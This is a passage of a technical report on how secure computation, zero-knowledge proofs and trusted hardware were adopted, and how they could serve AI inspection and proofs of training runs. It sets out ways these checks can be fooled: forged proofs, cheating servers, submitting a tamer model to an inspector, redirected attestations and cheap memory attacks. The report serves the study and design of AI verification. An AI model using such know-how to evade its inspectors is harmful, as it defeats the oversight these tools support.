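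*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains why nobody was suitable as the auctioneer. Danisco was unsuitable because bids reveal how productive a farm is and how well it is doing, which Danisco could have used when it renegotiated the farmers' contracts. But Danisco would not accept an auction run without its involvement, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

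The designers split the auctioneer's role between three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association DKS and SIMAP, the research project that developed the system. They also considered a cheaper scheme in which one party removes the names from encrypted bids and another decrypts them. They rejected it because even anonymous bids show how much farmers would trade at every price besides the one the auction set, which is valuable information for Danisco as the only buyer.

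The 1,229 bidders entered their bids on a web page, and their own computers split and encrypted them. With 4,000 possible prices, the bids came to about 9 million numbers. On 14 January 2008, representatives of the three organisations plugged USB sticks holding their keys into three ordinary laptops on a local network. The laptops compared total supply with total demand at the middle price, discarded the half of the price range that could not contain the final price, and repeated this about 12 times. Revealing the result of each comparison was safe because anyone who knows the final price can work it out.

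Damgård and Tomas Toft reported in ERCIM News that the computation took about thirty minutes. Most of that time was spent decrypting the shares, according to Talviste's *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2015). About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The auction then ran every year until 2015, when the industry no longer needed it, Antonsen writes in *From theory to reality* for Partisia, a company that Damgård co-founded.

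The lag from first construction to first real use is therefore 21 years, or 26 counting from Yao's question. The engineering took much less time. Bogetoft, Damgård and colleagues described their implementation of secure auctions in *Secure Computing, Economy, and Trust* (2005), three years before the farmers used one.

### What a cheating server could have done

The designers assumed that the three organisations running the servers would be semi-honest, meaning that they would follow the protocol and at most try to learn something from the data they saw. Bogetoft and colleagues write that none of the three seriously suspected the others of an active attack. The designers also left out protection against bidders who tampered with the bidding program, because they judged the risk too small to justify it.

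Rivals could not rely on this system. If the second server in the multiplication above shares out 122 instead of 121, the final shares still lie on a straight line, but that line starts at 32 instead of 35, and the other two servers detect nothing wrong. A server that did this during the auction could have corrupted a comparison and moved the price. Any two of the servers could also have pooled their shares and read every bid.

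Protocols that catch active cheating have existed in theory from the beginning. The 1987 approach makes each party prove, in zero knowledge, that it carried out every step correctly. Lindell and Pinkas wrote in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation* that this did not seem very practical. Fairplay used spot checks, in which the party that encrypts the circuit makes several copies, and the other party picks one at random to use and inspects the rest. With ten copies, a single rigged one goes undetected a tenth of the time, and lowering that chance to one in a million takes a million copies. Lindell and Pinkas designed a more efficient protocol against active cheating in 2007, a year before the auction.

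No protocol can stop someone from entering a false input, as Yao pointed out in 1982. This is harmless in an auction, since a bid is whatever the bidder says it is, but in an AI inspection the inspected party could enter the tamer model mentioned in the first section.

### Statistics, phones and signing keys

Estonian technology companies were the first to run a multi-party computation on real data over the internet. In 2011 their trade association used it to collect members' profits, labour costs and other figures, and published each list in sorted order without names. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson report in *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* that about half of the respondents to a small survey had submitted their data because of the security. But a single administrator had set up all three servers and could in principle have reconstructed the original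 figures. According to Talviste, the association's board decided after two rounds that it did not need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

In 2015 Estonian researchers used secure computation for official statistics, linking about 16 million tax records with 200,000 education records to find out whether IT students graduate late because they take jobs. Two of the three servers that ran the computation belonged to government bodies. In Boston, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers began using software from Boston University in the mid-2010s to measure pay gaps by sex and race, and more than a hundred employers took part in 2017. The software only has to add up their payroll figures, and addition takes the least computing work of any operation in secure computation.

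Collecting statistics from browsers and phones also mostly requires sums. In Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each device splits its answer between two servers and attaches a short proof that the answer is within the permitted range. The proof stops one user from distorting the total by reporting a million crashes. Mozilla tested Prio in Firefox in 2018, and around 2021 Apple and Google used it to collect statistics from their COVID-19 exposure alerts.

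Multi-party computation also protects the secret keys that control cryptocurrency. Anyone who steals such a key can take the money, so the owner splits the key between several machines, which sign each payment together without assembling it. Dyadic, a company founded by cryptographers including Yehuda Lindell, was offering such protection for companies' keys and passwords by 2015. Talviste notes that Dyadic's protocols were designed to withstand active cheating. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase agreed to buy the company, by then called Unbound Security, in 2021.

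Routine use therefore began 28 years after the first construction if Dyadic's early product counts, or about 34 years after if routine use means running on ordinary phones without the inventors' involvement. Almost all of these services compute one narrow function, such as a total, a sorted list or a signature. General software had been available since 2004, but most adopters needed only one small calculation, which specialists could make fast. The Estonian tax study was an exception, because its analysts had a general statistics package. Even the split signing keys do not count as use between rivals, since they mainly protect one owner against thieves.

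### Language models

Neural networks require much more computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems that run language models and similar networks privately, using multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. The largest model run with full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. The only larger one since then has 16 billion parameters but uses about 2.8 billion of them for each token.

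PUMA, the three-server system that reached 7 billion parameters, needed about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). The fastest recent systems use two servers and move much of the work to a preparation phase, in which a dealer gives the servers matched sets of keys. The keys let each server do its part of a comparison alone instead of exchanging messages bit by bit. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) used this method to run Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, with one graphics card per server. Such a card takes about 9 milliseconds just to read the model's weights once, so the overhead is roughly a thousandfold. Per token of prompt, this is four to five times faster than the best single-chip homomorphic encryption result in the previous section.

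That one run used up 160 gigabytes of keys. Sending them over a link that carries a gigabyte a second would take 160 seconds, about 15 times as long as the run itself. The servers can't reuse the keys, because the keys contain the random numbers that disguise every value, and using the same number to disguise two values would reveal the difference between them. The small model BERT-base takes 1.1 seconds with the two servers side by side, but Ma and colleagues project 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance link.

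Das and colleagues estimated what three leading designs would cost on larger models, per token:

| System | Largest models run (7–13 billion parameters) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two servers and a dealer) | 23–38 seconds, 255–419 GB of keys | 115 seconds, 1.4 TB of keys | 6.4 minutes, 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA (three servers) | 164 seconds, 2.1 GB of messages | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
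| BumbleBee (two parties, no helper) | 14 minutes, 5.6 GB of messages | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

The PUMA figure is for the second token of a reply, so it excludes the time to read the prompt. SIGMA's times exclude preparation. At SIGMA's projected speed, an inspector's secret test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about 32 hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. The test would also use 1.4 million gigabytes of keys, which would take two weeks to deliver over the 9.4-gigabit network that Das and colleagues assume.

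Much of this overhead depends on how much has to stay secret. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small network that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. With the drug, the protein and the weights all secret, each prediction took 481 megabytes of traffic. Dealer-made keys cut this to 41.5 megabytes. Keeping only the drug secret, and redesigning the network to take advantage of that, cut it to half a megabyte. The second reduction isn't available to an AI inspection, because both the questions and the weights have to stay secret. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default, so its 10.6 seconds is also optimistic for an inspection.

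The rate of improvement is hard to measure. Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs, whose published results are directly comparable. But Ma and colleagues ran SIGMA, a 2024 system, on their own hardware. FuseFSS was 1.17 times as fast on Llama-3.1-8B with 64 tokens, and 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast on most of the smaller models. Over two years, that's an improvement of 8 to 22% a year. At 20% a year, a 1,000-fold overhead would take 25 years to fall to tenfold. One pair of closely related systems is weak evidence for a trend, and a new kind of protocol could easily beat that rate, but the comparison doesn't support assuming that the overhead halves every year.

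Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties, as the sugar beet auction did, and only four protect against active cheating. The dealer is another weakness because it knows all the disguises. If it colluded with either server, it could read everything, so rival states would have to find a dealer they both trusted. Multi-party computation is therefore still a censored case for use between rivals, 39 years after the first construction.

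## Zero-knowledge proofs: slow until a market wanted them

Zero-knowledge proofs were defined in 1985 and remained theory for most of the 31 years before Zcash launched in October 2016. Cryptographers soon knew how to prove any statement that a computer can check efficiently, but the early proofs were long and slow to check. In the early 1990s they found succinct proofs, which are far shorter than the computation they concern and far quicker to check. AI verification needs succinct proofs because few verifiers own enough chips to repeat the computation. Zcash launched 24 years after Joe Kilian's succinct proofs of 1992.

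*Our highly subjective view on the history of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by the software company LambdaClass, attributes the delay to slow computers and the lack of a compelling use. Cloud computing supplied a use before cryptocurrency did. According to *A brief history of zero-knowledge proofs* (Weiss, 2023), researchers realised around 2010 that modern computers could run these proofs, and people who rented computers had a reason to want them. In 2013 came Pinocchio, a system from Microsoft Research and IBM that turned C programs into equations and produced 288-byte proofs. The first practical systems therefore came out of ordinary research, and the cryptocurrency market sped up later development.

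Zcash attaches a proof to each private payment showing that the payment creates no new money, while hiding the sender, the receiver and the amount. In 2016 Jens Groth published a method for making proofs that consist of only three points on an elliptic curve, and Zcash switched to it in 2018. The same upgrade cut the time to make a private payment from about 40 seconds to a few seconds, and the memory needed from over 3 gigabytes to about 40 megabytes.

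Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, brought a larger market for the proofs. It is slow because thousands of computers repeat every transaction. From about 2020, services called rollups began running batches of transactions on fast computers elsewhere and posting one proof that they had done so correctly. Most rollups hide nothing, as Riad Wahby of Carnegie Mellon told Weiss, and use the proofs only because they are quick to check. Companies also built general proof machines, which can prove that any program compiled for a simple processor ran correctly, so programmers no longer have to write the equations themselves. In 2025 Google added proofs of age to its phone wallet. The phone proves that a government-signed ID gives an age over 18 and reveals nothing else from the ID.

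Routine use therefore began 35 years after the 1985 definition if rollups count, or 40 years after it if routine use means an ordinary phone app. Zcash and the rollups also count as use between rivals, because any user could get rich by forging a proof and many thieves have the means to try. But no government has relied on these proofs to check another government's conduct, so for that purpose they are a censored case after 41 years.

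### Anonymous attestation, a narrow proof that shipped early

One kind of zero-knowledge proof became an industry standard more than a decade before Zcash. Computer makers were adding a security chip, the trusted platform module, that could prove to a website that the chip was genuine. If each chip did this with its own fixed key, websites could use that key to track the computer's owner. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed a scheme in which the chip proves that it holds an issuer-approved key without revealing which one. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the chip's standard, had already adopted the scheme when the three researchers published it in 2004.

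That was 19 years after the 1985 definition, but almost immediately after the design. It was quick because the industry body wanted the proof, and because the proof covered a single fixed statement that a slow, cheap chip could handle. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the speed came from demand and how much from the easy task. The proofs were also used less than the number of chips suggests, since few services ever asked for them. For AI, the case suggests that a proof of a narrow claim, such as "this chip is on the register", could become part of a standard long before a proof about a whole training run.

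### From a program to a proof

Suppose Ana has committed to a secret number, x = 3, and wants to prove the output of a program that computes x³ + x. The correct output is 30.

1. She writes the program as small equations: a = x × x, b = a × x, and output = b + x. The values are 9, 27 and 30.
2. She commits to all the values by publishing a fingerprint of them, so she can't change them later.
3. Ben sends a random number r. Ana has to show that the errors in the three equations, multiplied by r, r² and r³, add up to zero.
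4. Ben checks a short proof of that sum, using a procedure such as the sumcheck described in the first section, instead of checking every equation.

If Ana wants to claim an output of 32, she can set a to 10 and b to 29. The first equation is then off by 1, the second is off by −1, and the third holds. The two errors would cancel without the multipliers, but the multipliers make the total r − r², which is zero only when r is 0 or 1. If Ben picks r at random from 101 numbers, he has a 99 in 101 chance of catching her. With n equations, at most n values of r let a cheat pass, so real systems pick r from a very large range. Sable, the language-model prover from the first section, uses a range of about 2¹²⁴, so a cheat on a billion equations would have about a one in 2⁹⁴ chance of passing this step.

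The arithmetic also wraps around at a prime number, which creates another way to cheat. If the prime is 101, then 131 and 30 leave the same remainder when divided by it, so Ana can claim an output of 131 instead of 30 without breaking any equation. The programmer has to add equations that keep every value within range. This matters for language models because Solberg uses a prime of about two billion to make the prover fast, and some of the sums inside a model reach half that.

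### What the prover spends its time on

Producing a proof is slow mainly because of the commitments and the table lookups. Ron Rothblum, a cryptographer writing for the proof company Succinct, reports that almost every proof system in production spends its time computing cryptographic hashes, the functions that produce fingerprints. Lookups handle steps such as rounding. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves guarantees about small image-recognition networks. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, lookups took 43.6 of the 45.1 seconds. With layers of 1,024 neurons, the network has over a hundred times as many weights, but the proof took 107 seconds, only 2.4 times as long. Lookups took 66 of those seconds, and matrix multiplication took 8.5.

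Proving a matrix multiplication takes little extra work because one random check covers a whole matrix. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but proving the result adds only about n² more work. Large language models suit these proofs because they consist mostly of matrix multiplication. For 4,096 tokens of a 32.5-billion-parameter model, Sable's proof needs about 108 billion lookups, or one for every 1,200 of the model's roughly 130 trillion multiplications. This helps explain why the best language-model provers have an overhead below 100 times, while Rothblum puts the overhead of general proof machines at 10,000 to a million times.

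### The race to prove Ethereum blocks

The fastest recorded fall in proving cost came from a public race. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds. In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds its development, set a target of proving 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, with proofs under 300 kilobytes, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout*. Computers on the network could then check three independent proofs of each block instead of repeating its transactions.

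By December 2025 competing teams had met the speed target. Kadianakis (2025) reports in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and then to under 10 seconds for 99% of blocks on the target hardware. The cost had fallen 45-fold, which is the better measure of progress because a team can shorten the time just by adding chips. A 45-fold fall in about a year is far faster than anything in the history of homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation. But it is probably a poor guide to the long run, because several funded teams were working towards one published target from a starting point that nobody had optimised much.

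Some of the speed also depended on unproven mathematical conjectures. Many of the systems used them to justify short proofs that take little computation, and in 2025 researchers disproved some of the conjectures. Kadianakis gives the example of a system advertised at 100 bits of security that might offer only 80, which would make forging a proof about a million times easier. The Foundation then set deadlines for reaching 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year.

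### Forged proofs in deployed systems

Zcash ran for two years with a flaw that would have let anyone who found it create unlimited money. It launched with a variant of Pinocchio, and the public data that everyone used to make proofs included numbers that the designers should have left out. An attacker could use those numbers to forge a proof of a false payment. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018, about four years after the variant was published. The company fixed it that October and disclosed it in February 2019. It saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but that is hard to rule out because Zcash can hide the amounts people pay.

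Another common flaw arises because most deployed systems have no live checker like Ben to send random numbers. Instead, the prover computes r by hashing everything it has committed to. If the programmer leaves a value out of the hash, Ana can find out r first and then choose that value. Suppose r is 5. She sets a to 14 and b to 41, which makes the first equation wrong by 5 and the second by −1. The weighted errors, 5 × 5 and −1 × 25, cancel, so she can claim an output of 44. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits found mistakes of this kind in several proof libraries. In 2025 a similar one turned up in the private-token feature of Solana, another blockchain, where it would have let an attacker mint unlimited tokens. Developers patched it within days.

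Missing equations are even more common. Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws in proof systems in 2024, and in nearly all of those in the equations themselves, the programmer had left something unchecked. The same danger exists for AI. To test Sable, Solberg built a forgery that changes every token a small model generates. Sable rejects it, but would have accepted it if one of its range checks had been slightly looser. People found many of the flaws in proof systems because the systems handled real money, which gave them a reason to look. An inspection tool that only a few governments use would get much less of that testing.

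### Proofs about a language model's replies

Provers for language models went from small research models to commercial sizes in about two years. ZKML, a compiler from 2024, took about an hour to prove a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. The same year zkLLM reached 13 billion parameters. The newest systems go further:

| System | Model | Proved | Time and hardware | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
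|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, one A100 | 30 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds, one H100 | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one RTX PRO 6000 | 0.69 |

General tools are much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve, another recent prover, at 104 seconds for 16 tokens with the smallest GPT-2 model on 32 processor threads. Going from 4 to 32 tokens raised the time only about 1.8-fold, so most of the 104 seconds doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

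Some published estimates overstate how long these proofs take. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take 18 days. The calculation multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, as if every token needed its own pass, but the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens. A prover can wait until the reply is finished and prove it in one pass, as Sable does.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how fast overhead has fallen, excluding the effect of newer chips. A plain run needs about two operations per parameter and token. An A100 at half its peak speed does those in about 0.013 picoseconds, which puts zkLLM's overhead at about 2,400 times. An H100 at half its peak speed takes about 0.004 picoseconds, which puts FlashProve's at about 140 times. (The measured figure is 72, probably because ordinary serving of this model doesn't reach half of peak speed.) Overhead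 therefore fell 17-fold in two to two and a half years, or three- to fourfold a year. Both systems hide the weights, so none of the gain comes from revealing them.

Proving is now cheap enough for audits. At public prices, the Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Sable's overhead rises from 50 to about 90 when the baseline is SGLang, a fast open-source serving program. Memory is a tighter limit. The 4,096-token proof needs 37 gigabytes on the graphics card and 101 in the host computer. A 16,384-token proof needs 72 and 175, and a test with a 32,000-token sequence ran out of memory. FlashProve needs about 260 gigabytes of host memory.

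Both systems also have security gaps. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It doesn't check the random sampling that most chat services use to pick words, and a provider could cut a reply short without being detected.

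A faster approach is to spot-check the computation instead of proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But each check reveals some of the weights, and checking only a few paths can miss a small change.

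Zero-knowledge proofs for AI have benefited from the blockchain market. Anthropic notes that the people who built FlashProve include researchers affiliated with StarkWare and Succinct, two companies that build proof systems for blockchains. But AI customers have not yet adopted these proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company can show an auditor only a log in production today.

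### Proofs of training

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it is long, partly random, and cumulative. Each step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights. Rounding is also a bigger problem in training. A provider can serve a whole-number version of a finished model, but weight updates are often so small that coarse rounding would erase them.

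The measured systems therefore handle either small models or only part of training. Kaizen (2024) takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step on an A100 for a model with 13 billion parameters, but it only covers fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains small added matrices. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does the same kind of fine-tuning and reports 16.8 seconds and 23.6 gigabytes for a step of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove. The system then combines the proofs into a single 4.1-megabyte proof that a laptop checks in under a fifth of a second.

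*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about the finished model, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operations covered by the paper's benchmark take 131 seconds to prove. This method would work for a safety test. It can't show what data the developer used or how much computing the training took, so it isn't the kind of proof of training that a limit on training runs would need.

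### Proving a run of 10²⁶ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million hours on one H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. On 100,000 such chips, it would take 29 days and cost about $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The table shows what a proof of every step would take at three levels of overhead, and how many years would pass before the proof added only 10% to the cost of the run.

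| Overhead | Time to prove on 100,000 chips | Cost | Wait if overhead halves yearly | Wait if it falls fourfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (FlashProve's, for inference) | 5.7 years | $12.5 billion | 9.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 1,000 (one fine-tuning step, from Xia and colleagues) | 79 years | $174 billion | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 500,000 (estimate for full training, from Baker and colleagues) | 40,000 years | $87 trillion | 22.3 years | 11.1 years |

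The waits come from the overhead formula in the first section, with a tolerable overhead of 0.1 because the proof is computed in addition to the run. The top row is optimistic because it assumes that proving training adds no more overhead than proving inference. The middle row uses a measurement of fine-tuning, which changes far fewer weights than full training. The fourfold rate matches the best recent progress on inference proofs, but nobody has yet shown that training proofs can sustain it. On these figures, the overhead of a complete proof of such a run becomes tolerable in the early 2030s at the earliest, and around 2040 if overhead only halves each year.

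Proving only a random sample of steps would shorten the wait greatly. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving one step in 10,000 adds 10% to the run's total computation today. For a run of a million steps, that is 100 proofs. A developer who faked 3% of the steps would go undetected with a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. One who faked 0.1% would go undetected 90% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for confirming facts about the bulk of a run, such as its total computing, but would probably miss a thousand steps on forbidden data.

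The developer must also be unable to invent the record after learning which steps the auditor picked. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a design for this. The developer commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. During the run, its chips publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, and devices on the network cables fingerprint the traffic between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the developer runs it again and proves that randomly chosen values match the fingerprints. The design checks the floating-point arithmetic that the chips use, so the developer doesn't have to train in whole numbers.

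Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training, excluding the proofs themselves, and that a deployable proof of concept could exist within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, that added 1.6 to 8.2%. But for one common way of splitting a model across chips, the existing settings for exact repeatability cut the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89%, and the proposed fix is still only a design. Storage is another problem. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of a million steps would take 810 petabytes. The developer could instead keep occasional copies and recompute the steps between them, but that also requires exact repeatability.

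The estimate also leaves out much of what leading developers now do. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, that use only some of their parameters for each token, and it has 13 listed open problems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, also relies on random samples of committed records, but it proposes checking them by recomputing them on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback.

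## Trusted execution environments: fast to ship, slow to become secure

Chip makers have usually shipped a trusted execution environment within three years of publishing its design, while the cryptographic methods all took much longer to reach users. Researchers have usually published a serious break within three years after that. Adoption is quick because the chip runs the computation normally, at nearly full speed, and adds only encryption and a signed statement. But anyone who extracts the signing key from one chip can sign false statements.

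### How a chip proves what it is running

The protection has four parts:

1. **A key in the chip.** The maker fuses a unique secret into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives its signing key from it. The maker also certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The chip mixes every fingerprint into a running total that software cannot overwrite.
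3. **Encrypted memory.** The chip encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules, using keys that the operating system never receives.
4. **Attestation.** A remote user sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the running total. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old attestation as a new one.

Suppose each step multiplies the running total by 10, adds the new fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the firmware, the loader and the operating system have the fingerprints 23, 41 and 8, the total goes from 0 to 23, then 77, then 2. If someone swaps in a loader with the fingerprint 42, the total goes to 23, then 78, then 12. The remote user expects 2, sees 12 and refuses to send any data. With this toy rule, an attacker could easily find another program that brings the total back to 2. Real chips use a cryptographic hash,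 and nobody knows a practical way to find such a program when the total is computed with one.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that trusted execution environments separate the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. The customer therefore trusts the chip maker instead of the cloud company. Somebody also has to check that the approved software does what it should, because an attestation only identifies the software.

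AI servers add a second chip maker, because NVIDIA requires its protected AI chips to work with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own trusted execution environment. NVIDIA also runs verification services for its chips' attestations. Outsiders can check only part of this system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who studied it at IBM and Ohio State University, list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to checking it.

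Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research showing that an attacker can divert a connection from the server a user has checked to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects the system that WhatsApp uses for private AI features. In an AI inspection, an inspector could check an approved server but send the secret test questions to a different machine.

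### Dates of design, shipment and cloud use

The idea is much older than cloud computing. In 1987 IBM researchers described a physically protected processor that would run software without letting the processor's owner copy it. In his 1994 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Bennet Yee worked out how a secure coprocessor, a small protected computer inside a larger one, could check the larger computer's start-up software and hold electronic money. IBM began selling such a coprocessor, the 4758, in 1997. It erased its keys if anyone tried to open it, and banks used it to protect the codes for cash cards.

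Later products put cheaper protection into ordinary machines. The trusted platform module, the PC security chip from the previous section, stores keys and start-up measurements but doesn't run the user's programs. ARM's TrustZone divides a phone's processor into an ordinary side and a protected side that handles data such as fingerprints and payment keys. Intel's SGX was the first widely sold design meant to let customers run their own programs on a computer whose owner they didn't trust.

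| Hardware | Design made public | Shipped | Ordinary cloud use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure coprocessor (IBM 4758) | 1987–94, in research | 1997 | None in this form |
| Trusted platform module | 2001 | About 2002 | About 2019, imitated in software |
| ARM TrustZone | 2003 | Mid-2000s | None; used in phones |
| Intel SGX | 2013 | 2015 | 2020 |
| AMD SEV | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
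| Intel TDX | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Nvidia confidential computing (H100) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | June 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024, in Apple's own service |

SGX reached ordinary cloud use five years after it shipped, partly because programmers had to split each program into a protected and an unprotected part. Two later designs, AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, reached the cloud within one to three years of shipping. They protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents), so customers can run their existing software unchanged.

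Apple could move even faster because it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. An iPhone sends its AI requests only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect that software, but users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

The dates in the table understate how long development took, because companies work on a chip for years before they announce it. Nvidia filed patents on its confidential computing in 2021, according to Gu and colleagues, and released the feature in 2023. Each product also built on earlier ones, so counting from its announcement leaves out earlier work, as dating zero-knowledge proofs from Pinocchio does. If Yee's thesis counts as the first construction, the first real use came three years later with IBM's card. Routine use came 13 years after the thesis, in 2007, when Windows began using the trusted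 platform module to protect encrypted disks. Ordinary cloud use of protected programs came 26 years after it.

### From shipment to breaks, and from breaks to repair

In August 2018, less than three years after SGX shipped, two teams announced that they could read everything it protected. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) also extracted the keys that sign attestations and used them to convince a remote party that a program was running inside SGX when it was running outside, under their control. SGX attestations do not reveal which machine signed them, a privacy feature derived from the 2004 anonymous attestation scheme. As Van Bulck and colleagues point out, a single compromised machine therefore undermines trust in every SGX machine.

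Intel repaired the flaw fairly quickly. The first team reported it on 3 January 2018, and Intel told eWEEK that it had released updates for the chips before the public announcement on 14 August. According to Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, updated chips also carry a higher version number in their attestations, so a customer can reject machines that lack the repair. But the flaw had existed since 2015, and an attacker who found it earlier would probably have left no trace. Mark Silberstein, one of the discoverers, complained on the blog of SIGARCH, a computer architecture society, that Intel had not kept the researchers informed during the embargo. He was also worried that everyone depends on the chip maker to handle such a problem.

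The other designs have similar histories:

| Hardware | Shipped | A major published break | Gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | October 2015 | Foreshadow, August 2018 | 2.8 years | Chip and software updates, about seven months after the first report |
| AMD SEV | June 2017 | SEVered, May 2018 | 0.9 years | A new design, SEV-SNP, in chips from March 2021 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | CacheWarp, November 2023 | 2.7 years | Chip update |
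| Intel TDX | January 2023 | TEE.fail, October 2025 | 2.8 years | None; Intel considers the attack out of scope |
| Nvidia confidential computing | 2023 | TEE.fail, October 2025 | About 2 years | Depends on the Intel or AMD processor beside it |

The gaps are upper limits, because some of these designs had earlier, narrower breaks. The type of repair matters more than the exact gap. Intel could fix Foreshadow with updates, but the original SEV had no protection against a cloud operator that tampered with encrypted memory, so customers had to wait nearly three years after SEVered for new chips.

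SEV-SNP closed that gap, but researchers kept finding others. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Three more software-only attacks appeared in 2026. Fabricked let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware. In September the same research project published XCA's *Mior* (2026), which gave the operator the same powers through another flaw in the same part of the chip. *SKYFALL* (2026) recovered data from protected virtual machines in a different way.

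The year's published breaks show that five years of repairs to SEV-SNP had not removed all the serious flaws. They don't prove that the chips have become less secure, because the number of breaks partly depends on how many researchers are looking. AMD also leaves some leaks unrepaired. In *SNPeek*, its response to a research tool of the same name, AMD classes the side-channel leaks that the tool demonstrates as known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

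### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a cheap device attached to a server's memory. A fourth followed in September 2026. All four also require control of the server's software, which a cloud operator already has.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What the researchers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Under $50 | Data protected by Intel SGX; AMD virtual machines, in which they could plant hidden backdoors |
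| WireTap (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys; through them, Nvidia's attestation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | Protected data on Intel TDX, and its attestations; AMD SEV-SNP is also affected |

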